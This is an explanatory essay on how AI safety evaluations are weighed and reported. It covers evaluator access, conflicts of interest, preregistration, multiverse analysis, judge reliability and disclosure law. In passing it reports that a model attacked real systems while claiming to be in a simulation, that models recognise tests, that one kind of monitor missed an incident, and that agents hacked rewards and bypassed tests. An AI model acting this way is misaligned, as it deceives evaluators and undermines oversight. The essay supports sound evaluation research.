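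Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. In Anthropic's incidents the models were told they were in a simulation, and Mythos 5 kept repeating this while it attacked real systems. In July Anthropic took this as a sign that the model believed it was in a simulation. By September Anthropic thought the reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs from its words alone. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss any bad result by saying the model believed nothing was at stake.

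Supporting a lower risk estimate than behavioural tests can justify takes evidence that doesn't depend on the model mistaking a test for real use. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic acknowledged in November that the latest models often treat situations as possible tests, which makes their real behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic still rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, drawing on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability (examining a model's internal workings).

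This mix is sensible, but each part has limits. Outside testers face the same problem if they use the same kinds of test. Interpretability gave only weak evidence in the Mythos 5 incident, which one kind of monitor would have missed. Real use is probably the best check, because examining a model's ordinary work can show whether it behaves well only in tests, but rare and serious failures may be discovered only after they happen.

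### Access and evidence

Most readers can't repeat any of this weighing because they don't have the transcripts. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that this is the main thing to fix. Cotra works on METR's investigations but wrote in a personal capacity.

Cotra argues that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims on the subject are too vague to verify or disprove. Sending in auditors to confirm those claims would therefore achieve little. Cotra thinks outside investigators should instead work like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust their judgement on difficult questions.

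Cotra sees three benefits. Companies could learn in detail from each other's safety work, which competitors find hard to share privately. Scientists who don't profit from faster development could help decide what counts as adequate. And outsiders could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

The last point seems the strongest, because readers can't tell from a private verdict of "low" whether the evaluator was careful. The first is less certain, since companies may refuse to publish details that would help their competitors. Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited time rule out complete openness, and admits that METR's own report on an OpenAI incident described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

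Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make sure that evaluators' new access to AI companies produces useful results. METR's two reviews of the August report show how much access can vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, so they could check whether the argument was coherent but not whether the underlying facts were right. For its review of the section on automated research, METR also had extensive non-public data.

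Better access makes METR's opinion more trustworthy, but under either arrangement the public sees only that opinion and whatever METR can publish to support it.

### What the evaluators admit about themselves

METR is unusually frank about the limits of its *Frontier Risk Report*. Participating companies could withdraw without public disclosure at any point before approving the use of their private information. They could also redact that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to the conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It attributes some of these choices to its need for good working relationships.

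The option for companies to leave silently matters most for interpreting the results. Four companies took part to the end, and a reader can't tell whether a fifth left because it disliked what METR was finding. The reporting could therefore be selective even if nobody suppressed a result. However, the companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR calls this a real improvement on earlier arrangements. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review, but it didn't, and it made no redactions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the *Frontier Risk Report* the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far. That may be true, but METR also says the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

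Outside evaluators also have little time for testing. NPR reports that the nonprofit SecureBio had four business days to test one of OpenAI's Astra models, though a voluntary standard for evaluators says at least 20 are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research says outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice.

Some outside evaluators have ties to AI companies. METR has disclosed that it gets free use of AI products, shares a building with some AI company staff, and has employees with close personal relationships with people at those companies. It takes no other payment from them. The consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic chose for its first embedded evaluation, also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its products. The two companies' announcements didn't mention the possible conflict of interest.

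These disclosures suggest that any errors are likely to make a verdict too reassuring, so a critical finding from METR probably deserves a little more weight than a reassuring one. They don't show that any verdict is wrong.

### The case for expert judgement

Robin Bloomfield, who worked in nuclear safety before advising the British government on AI evaluations, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave few people who could tell whether an oddity in a transcript is harmless or serious.

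Judgement can also account for things that a formula can't. Anthropic's own argument gave a result of "very low", but the company set that result aside because the incidents had made it doubt the argument itself. A fixed rule for combining the eight claims might also have reached "low", because of the last one, but it could not have accounted for that doubt. Similarly, when METR reviewed the February report, it could reject the evidence and still use newer tests to reach the same conclusion, whereas a mechanical check would have had to accept or reject the conclusion along with its evidence.

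Some evidence is also hard to publish. METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic sabotage risk report drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. People may speak more openly in interviews if they know the transcript won't be published, and an experienced interviewer may notice an evasive answer that wouldn't be apparent in a summary. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that evaluators now have "pretty strong evidence" that current models aren't pursuing long-term goals beyond their tasks. That conclusion comes from many observations of how models misbehave, and no single test score would support it.

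These points justify giving experts the final say, but the experts can still explain their reasons publicly. They could publish what evidence they can and describe the rest by type, or state what finding would have changed their minds. METR published both its original review of Anthropic's February report and an updated version, and recommended the original because it addressed the report as Anthropic first wrote it. Readers can compare the two to see what changed after METR and Anthropic talked.

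## Methods that make conclusions across studies more reliable

Researchers who preregister a study publish their plan before they see the data. Anyone can then check the finished report against the plan, just as readers can compare METR's original review of Anthropic's February report with the updated one. This makes it harder for researchers to measure many outcomes and report only the best one, or to present a surprising result as one they had predicted.

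### What happened when heart trials had to register

The best-known evidence for preregistration comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. Researchers had registered all of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, in a public database before publication.

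Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to call that measure the main outcome, about half of the trials could have reported a success, close to the old rate.

Kaplan and Irvin warn that their study can't show that registration caused the drop, because other things had also changed. Usual care for heart patients had improved, which makes a new drug's extra benefit harder to detect, and the institute had become more closely involved in running its trials.

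Another possible cause, a change in what the trials measured, doesn't explain much of the drop. In their list, the main outcome was a measurement such as blood pressure or the width of an artery in 16 of the 30 earlier trials but only four of the later ones. Such measurements are easier to change than the number of deaths. But among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks or other illness, seven of 14 showed a benefit before 2000 and one of 21 afterwards.

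The evidence from psychology on preregistration is mixed. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, describe three earlier comparisons in which preregistered studies had a smaller share of positive results than others (64% against 79%, 44% against 96%, and 48% against 66%). They then matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones that weren't preregistered, and found no difference in the share of positive results, the size of effects or the number of statistical errors. The preregistered studies had larger samples, which detect more real effects, and this could have hidden a fall in false positives.

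The widest of those gaps, 44% positive results against 96%, comes from Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before anyone collects data. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* cites what must be the same comparison as evidence that the format removes publication bias, but gives the share of negative results (56% against 4%). The two sets of figures should therefore count as one piece of evidence. Van den Akker and colleagues left Registered Reports out of their sample, so a binding promise to publish may matter more than filing a plan in advance. Researchers may also choose the format for claims they already doubt, which alone would produce more negative results.

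### Preregistered studies of AI safety

Preregistration is still rare in AI safety evaluation. Gringras (2026) calls it "virtually non-existent" in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, but a few studies from 2026 show what it adds.

The most useful example is OpenAI's attempt to forecast how often a new model would misbehave, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The team took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A judge model then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After release, the team counted the same kinds in real conversations with the new model. For GPT-5.4, they froze the forecasts before looking at the real rates, though they had changed the method once after the model's release.

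The preregistered prediction was that the new method's forecasts would beat two simpler ones. The first assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model, and the new method did not beat it on average (p = 0.66). The second used OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The new method did beat that one, but the result was only just significant (p = 0.047). That test covered nine categories, so there are 2⁹, or 512, ways of assigning each category's gain or loss to one method or the other. The p-value means that 24 of these were at least as favourable to the new method as the actual result. Correcting for testing two predictions would have lowered the threshold to 0.025, and the result would have missed it.

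Williams and colleagues also report that their method did much better for categories of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For GPT-5.4, it beat the no-change forecast in eight of 11 such categories. But nobody can know before release which categories will change that much. Because the team registered its predictions, readers can see that the overall comparison was the planned test and that the method failed it.

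This study also follows models from testing into use, which was missing from the evidence for the *International AI Safety Report*'s "evaluation gap". Across three releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That is less impressive than it sounds because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so the no-change forecast would probably score well too. In its worst miss, the method predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. The rates also come from a judge model and cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

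Other teams have preregistered experiments on AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 17 such experiments, in which agents received programming problems with one faulty test and a rule against bypassing tests. The total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once per round, so it overstates the number of independent observations. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) covers four studies of safety interventions, three of them preregistered. The researchers had to update one preregistered plan twice because they replaced models.

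*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a template for preregistration plans. The template includes the exact model version and the date of access, because a provider can change how a model behaves without changing its name.

Preregistration is harder to verify in AI research because a test may take only hours to run, so a researcher could look at the results before filing a "plan". *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) avoids this by using models that are not yet available. The researchers first tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered a full protocol for models that four companies had not yet released, and later ran it on the six that qualified. A developer could do the same by publishing, with each system card, the tests and pass marks for its next model. Readers could then check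 that the developer hadn't moved a capability threshold after seeing the score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) already gives full credit only to reports that state whether the developer preregistered what would have changed its conclusion.

A registered plan can also be wrong, so a good study lists where it departed from the plan. Gringras found that the test items registered to measure sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) actually tested facts about AI, so the study used them as a control and added new items through an addendum to the plan. An earlier version of the paper also departed from the plan by using keywords to detect refusals, and the direction of its results was unstable. The current version uses the registered judge model.

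Registering plans would help most if outsiders could see which results were never published. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the positive one. The nearest thing to a register for AI is *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared format and growing public collection of evaluation results. It records the settings behind each score, which makes published results much easier to compare. But unlike a medical register, which lists trials before their results appear, it contains only reported results, so it couldn't show that a developer ran 20 tests and published three.

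### Reporting every reasonable analysis

Even an honest researcher with one dataset has to make many choices, and a different set of choices might have reversed the conclusion. In a multiverse analysis, also called a specification curve, the researcher runs every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. For a comparison of two models' safety, the steps are:

1. State the question and the measure, such as the difference in the share of safe answers.
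2. List each decision on which competent people could disagree, including which benchmarks to use, which judge model, how to weight the categories and how to treat empty or unreadable answers.
3. Remove combinations that make no sense, and give the reasons before seeing any results.
4. Calculate the difference for every remaining combination.
5. Show all the differences in order of size, and identify the choices that change the answer most.
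6. Shuffle the models' labels many times and repeat the whole analysis, to see how often chance alone would produce results as consistent.

The four-benchmark comparison by Li and colleagues is a small example, using the eleven of its twelve models that have all four scores. Picking the safest model requires at least two choices: how to combine the scores, and whether to reverse the AgentDojo column, which is probably printed the wrong way round. Each cell below gives the safest model.

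| Rule | AgentDojo as printed | AgentDojo reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all four benchmarks | Qwen 3.5 Plus | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Lowest worst score | Qwen 3.5 Plus and GPT-OSS-120B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Average of AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 is safest in four of the six analyses, but the analyses are not equally plausible, so this doesn't mean it has a two-in-three chance of being the safest model. The table is more useful for showing that the answer depends on the direction of one column, so a careful buyer should check that direction first.

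Gringras used the method in a much larger study of scaffolds, the software that wraps a model in extra steps. The study covered six models, four benchmarks and 60,112 scored answers. In one scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer. The main analysis found that this scaffold lowered safety by a trivial 0.8 percentage points, but 74.2% of 384 alternative analyses found that it significantly improved safety. A researcher who ran only one analysis could have published either result in good faith.

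Another scaffold, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has separate calls to the model answer them and then combines the answers. It lowered measured safety by 7.3 points, and the loss was significant in all 18 of the main alternative analyses. But those analyses shared a flaw, because the scaffold usually dropped the multiple-choice options before passing on the parts, which in effect changed the test. When Gringras put the options back for some of the questions, four of the five models tested recovered 40% to 91% of their loss, and Llama 4 recovered none. Much of the apparent loss of safety therefore came from the change in the test, which reanalysing the same answers could not have revealed.

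The number of possible analyses also grows quickly with the number of choices. Gringras listed 29 choices, which would give more than 500 million analyses even with only two options each. The registered plan was to run 1,000 to 2,000, and the study ran 402. Selecting which analyses to run gives researchers back some of the freedom that the method is meant to remove, so they should list the analyses in the preregistration.

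### Reporting formats and how far evaluators follow them

Reporting formats deal with a simpler fault, which is that readers can't judge a result without knowing how somebody produced it. Li and colleagues propose that every safety benchmark for agents should report at least eight things:

- the threat it covers and how much authority the agent has
- how realistic the environment is
- a joint measure of safety and usefulness
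- the rate of over-refusal
- harm scores weighted by severity
- variation between repeated runs, with 95% confidence intervals
- how the developers checked any judge model
- how closely scores follow general ability

Few existing benchmarks come close to meeting this standard. Of the 40 in the paper's catalogue, three use a joint measure of safety and usefulness, two weight harm by severity and one measures over-refusal. The paper's comparison of twelve models gives confidence intervals but no over-refusal rates. Checking against the eight items would not have revealed the probable error in the AgentDojo column.

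*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a record of the people and conditions behind an evaluation. An audit card would give the evaluators' background, what they tested and how, their access and time, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed the work. It would also justify the main choices and state the assumptions and limits. The researchers scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on each of these points, using a scale of 0 to 2. The average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and lowest on the selection and payment of evaluators (0.15). The scores measure only how fully a report describes an evaluation, so a poor evaluation would score well if it were fully reported.

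The EvalEval coalition takes a third approach, describing scores that have already been published. Its website, Evaluation Cards, shows whether outsiders could reproduce a score, which risks the tests covered, who ran them and whether two models' scores are comparable. It does not rank models or certify them as safe, and it treats a blank as "not reported". Only about 3% of the scores in its collection have complete documentation of the test set-up. The rest may lack anything from one detail to all of them, so the figure doesn't mean they are worthless. The accompanying paper, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), also covers whether an evaluation's developers published a plan before they built it.

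In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation released voluntary draft guidelines for automated benchmark tests of language models, according to *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026).

Some evidence suggests that researchers change what they report when journals require a standard format. Medical journals adopted a standard called CONSORT, which asks for a diagram accounting for every participant. Among the heart trials Kaplan and Irvin reviewed, the share of papers with such a diagram rose from 17% before 2000 to 56% afterwards, so almost half still left it out.

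### Reruns, human checks and the product people use

A second team can find faults that a report doesn't mention. METR, for example, got more than twice Anthropic's score from the same model on the same AI research tasks. For a rerun to be informative, the teams need to use the same tests. Li and colleagues suggest an "anchor suite" of eight to ten benchmarks covering every kind of risk. That would reduce the freedom to choose flattering tests, but it wouldn't justify averaging the scores. Gringras estimated the reliability of ranking models by their average score on four safety benchmarks as 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so the ranking could be anywhere from useless to very good.

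The way a test poses its questions also matters. When Gringras turned multiple-choice questions about sycophancy into open-ended ones, GPT-5.2 lost first place among five models to Claude Opus 4.6, whose score rose from 42.1% to 75.0%. The two versions also used different scoring methods, so the change can't be attributed to question format alone.

Encarnación and colleagues tested another common assumption, that a model behaves the same in a consumer product as through the application programming interface (API) that evaluators use. In an audit published in August 2026, they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant 401 questions from two safety benchmarks through both the ChatGPT website and the API, each with and without web search. They asked each question three times in each of the four conditions, collecting 4,812 answers.

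Without search, the website was less accurate than the interface by 2.6 points on SafetyBench and 2.8 on the other benchmark. With search, accuracy fell in both settings. On SafetyBench, the interface fell from 88.5% to 80.6% and the website only from 85.9% to 84.4%, which made the website more accurate. In the least consistent condition, 21% of questions got different answers across the three attempts. Answers from the website and the interface disagreed with each other more often than repeated answers from either one did, so chance variation doesn't explain the whole gap. The audit covers one model, used without an account.

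Encarnación and colleagues go too far in arguing that a safeguard is "functionally useless" if a user can get past it by asking again. Their worry is partly justified, since a model that refuses 90% of the time has a 65% chance of answering at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But the audit recorded only six refusals, all to multiple-choice questions about social bias, so it can't show how safeguards perform on dangerous requests.

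Reruns don't help if every team uses the same unreliable judge model. Evaluators measure agreement between two judges with Cohen's kappa, which allows for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In Gringras's study, GPT-5.2 rescored a sample of answers and agreed with the original scores on 179 of 198, or 90%. Chance would have produced about 54% agreement, which gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.79. But most of those answers were multiple choice, which software can mark by a fixed rule. On the one benchmark that needed a judge, kappa was 0.49. The checkers were mostly other AI models, which may make the same mistakes as the judge, and Gringras acknowledges that a blind check by people would be stronger.

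Human labels would also let evaluators correct a score. If people find that the judge catches a share s of real violations and wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers, then

true violation rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

The judges in the AILuminate example catch every violation but wrongly flag 10% of harmless answers (f = 0.10), so this correction turns the flagged rate of 11.8% back into the true rate of (0.118 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 2%. A fairly small sample is enough to identify a bad judge. With 200 labels, an agreement rate of 90% has a margin of error of about four points. The correction needs more labels when violations are rare, because a small error in f then changes the corrected rate a lot.

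### What the law requires

Staufer and colleagues also checked 21 laws, voluntary standards and company policies for guidance on reporting evaluations. Only eight called for information about the integrity of the process, such as how evaluators were chosen, and only two called for information about the evaluators' access and resources. Of the six jurisdictions covered, only the European Union had rules that called for every feature of an audit card. That finding is based on a draft of the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act.

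The final code came out in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. Signatories with the most capable models send the EU's AI Office a report on each of those models, with its evaluation results and the reasons for judging the risk acceptable. Signatories need to publish a summary only where it helps to assess or reduce serious risks, so the public gets less information.

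California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. The developer may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but it must describe in general terms what it removed. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

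Both sets of rules give developers a reason to report, and false statements now carry a legal risk. But neither requires developers to register their tests in advance, so a summary can be accurate and still be based on a favourable selection of results.

### Cost, speed, security and tests that wear out

Most of these methods add little work or expense to a study. Writing a plan takes little time compared with running the study, and a multiverse analysis mostly reuses answers that the researcher has already collected. Repeated runs and human labels cost money, and Staufer and colleagues accept that full reporting could burden small organisations. A sensible rule would require the most from the companies with the most capable models, as California does.

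Release schedules are a more serious obstacle. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that the time needed for an evaluation often conflicts with commercial pressure to release quickly. Registering tests for the next model early moves some of the work to a quieter period. In psychology, preregistered studies took no longer to publish than others. But even with a registered plan, developers can't complete an eight-week laboratory trial in a two-week gap between finishing a model and releasing it.

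Some plans, such as one for a detailed test of weapons knowledge, would help an attacker if they were public. A developer can file such a plan with a trusted third party, and STREAM accepts this. The developer can also publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code computed from the document. Changing even one word would change the code, so an evaluator who later reads the plan can confirm that it is the original.

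Public tests lose value because later models may learn the answers in training. Developers can avoid much of this by publishing the method and the pass mark while keeping the questions private. OpenAI's forecasting method avoids it by drawing new conversations from recent use each time. Williams and colleagues found that a public collection of chats gave weaker but still informative forecasts, so outsiders could try the method without private data. Staufer and colleagues also want evaluators to say when a result will go out of date, for example after further training of the model, which none of the 20 reports they examined did.

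Keeping test questions private prevents outsiders from checking the scoring, so an error like the probable reversal in the AgentDojo column could go unnoticed for years. The organization running a test could release each set of questions, answers and scores when it retires that set, so that others can look for mistakes while the current set stays private.
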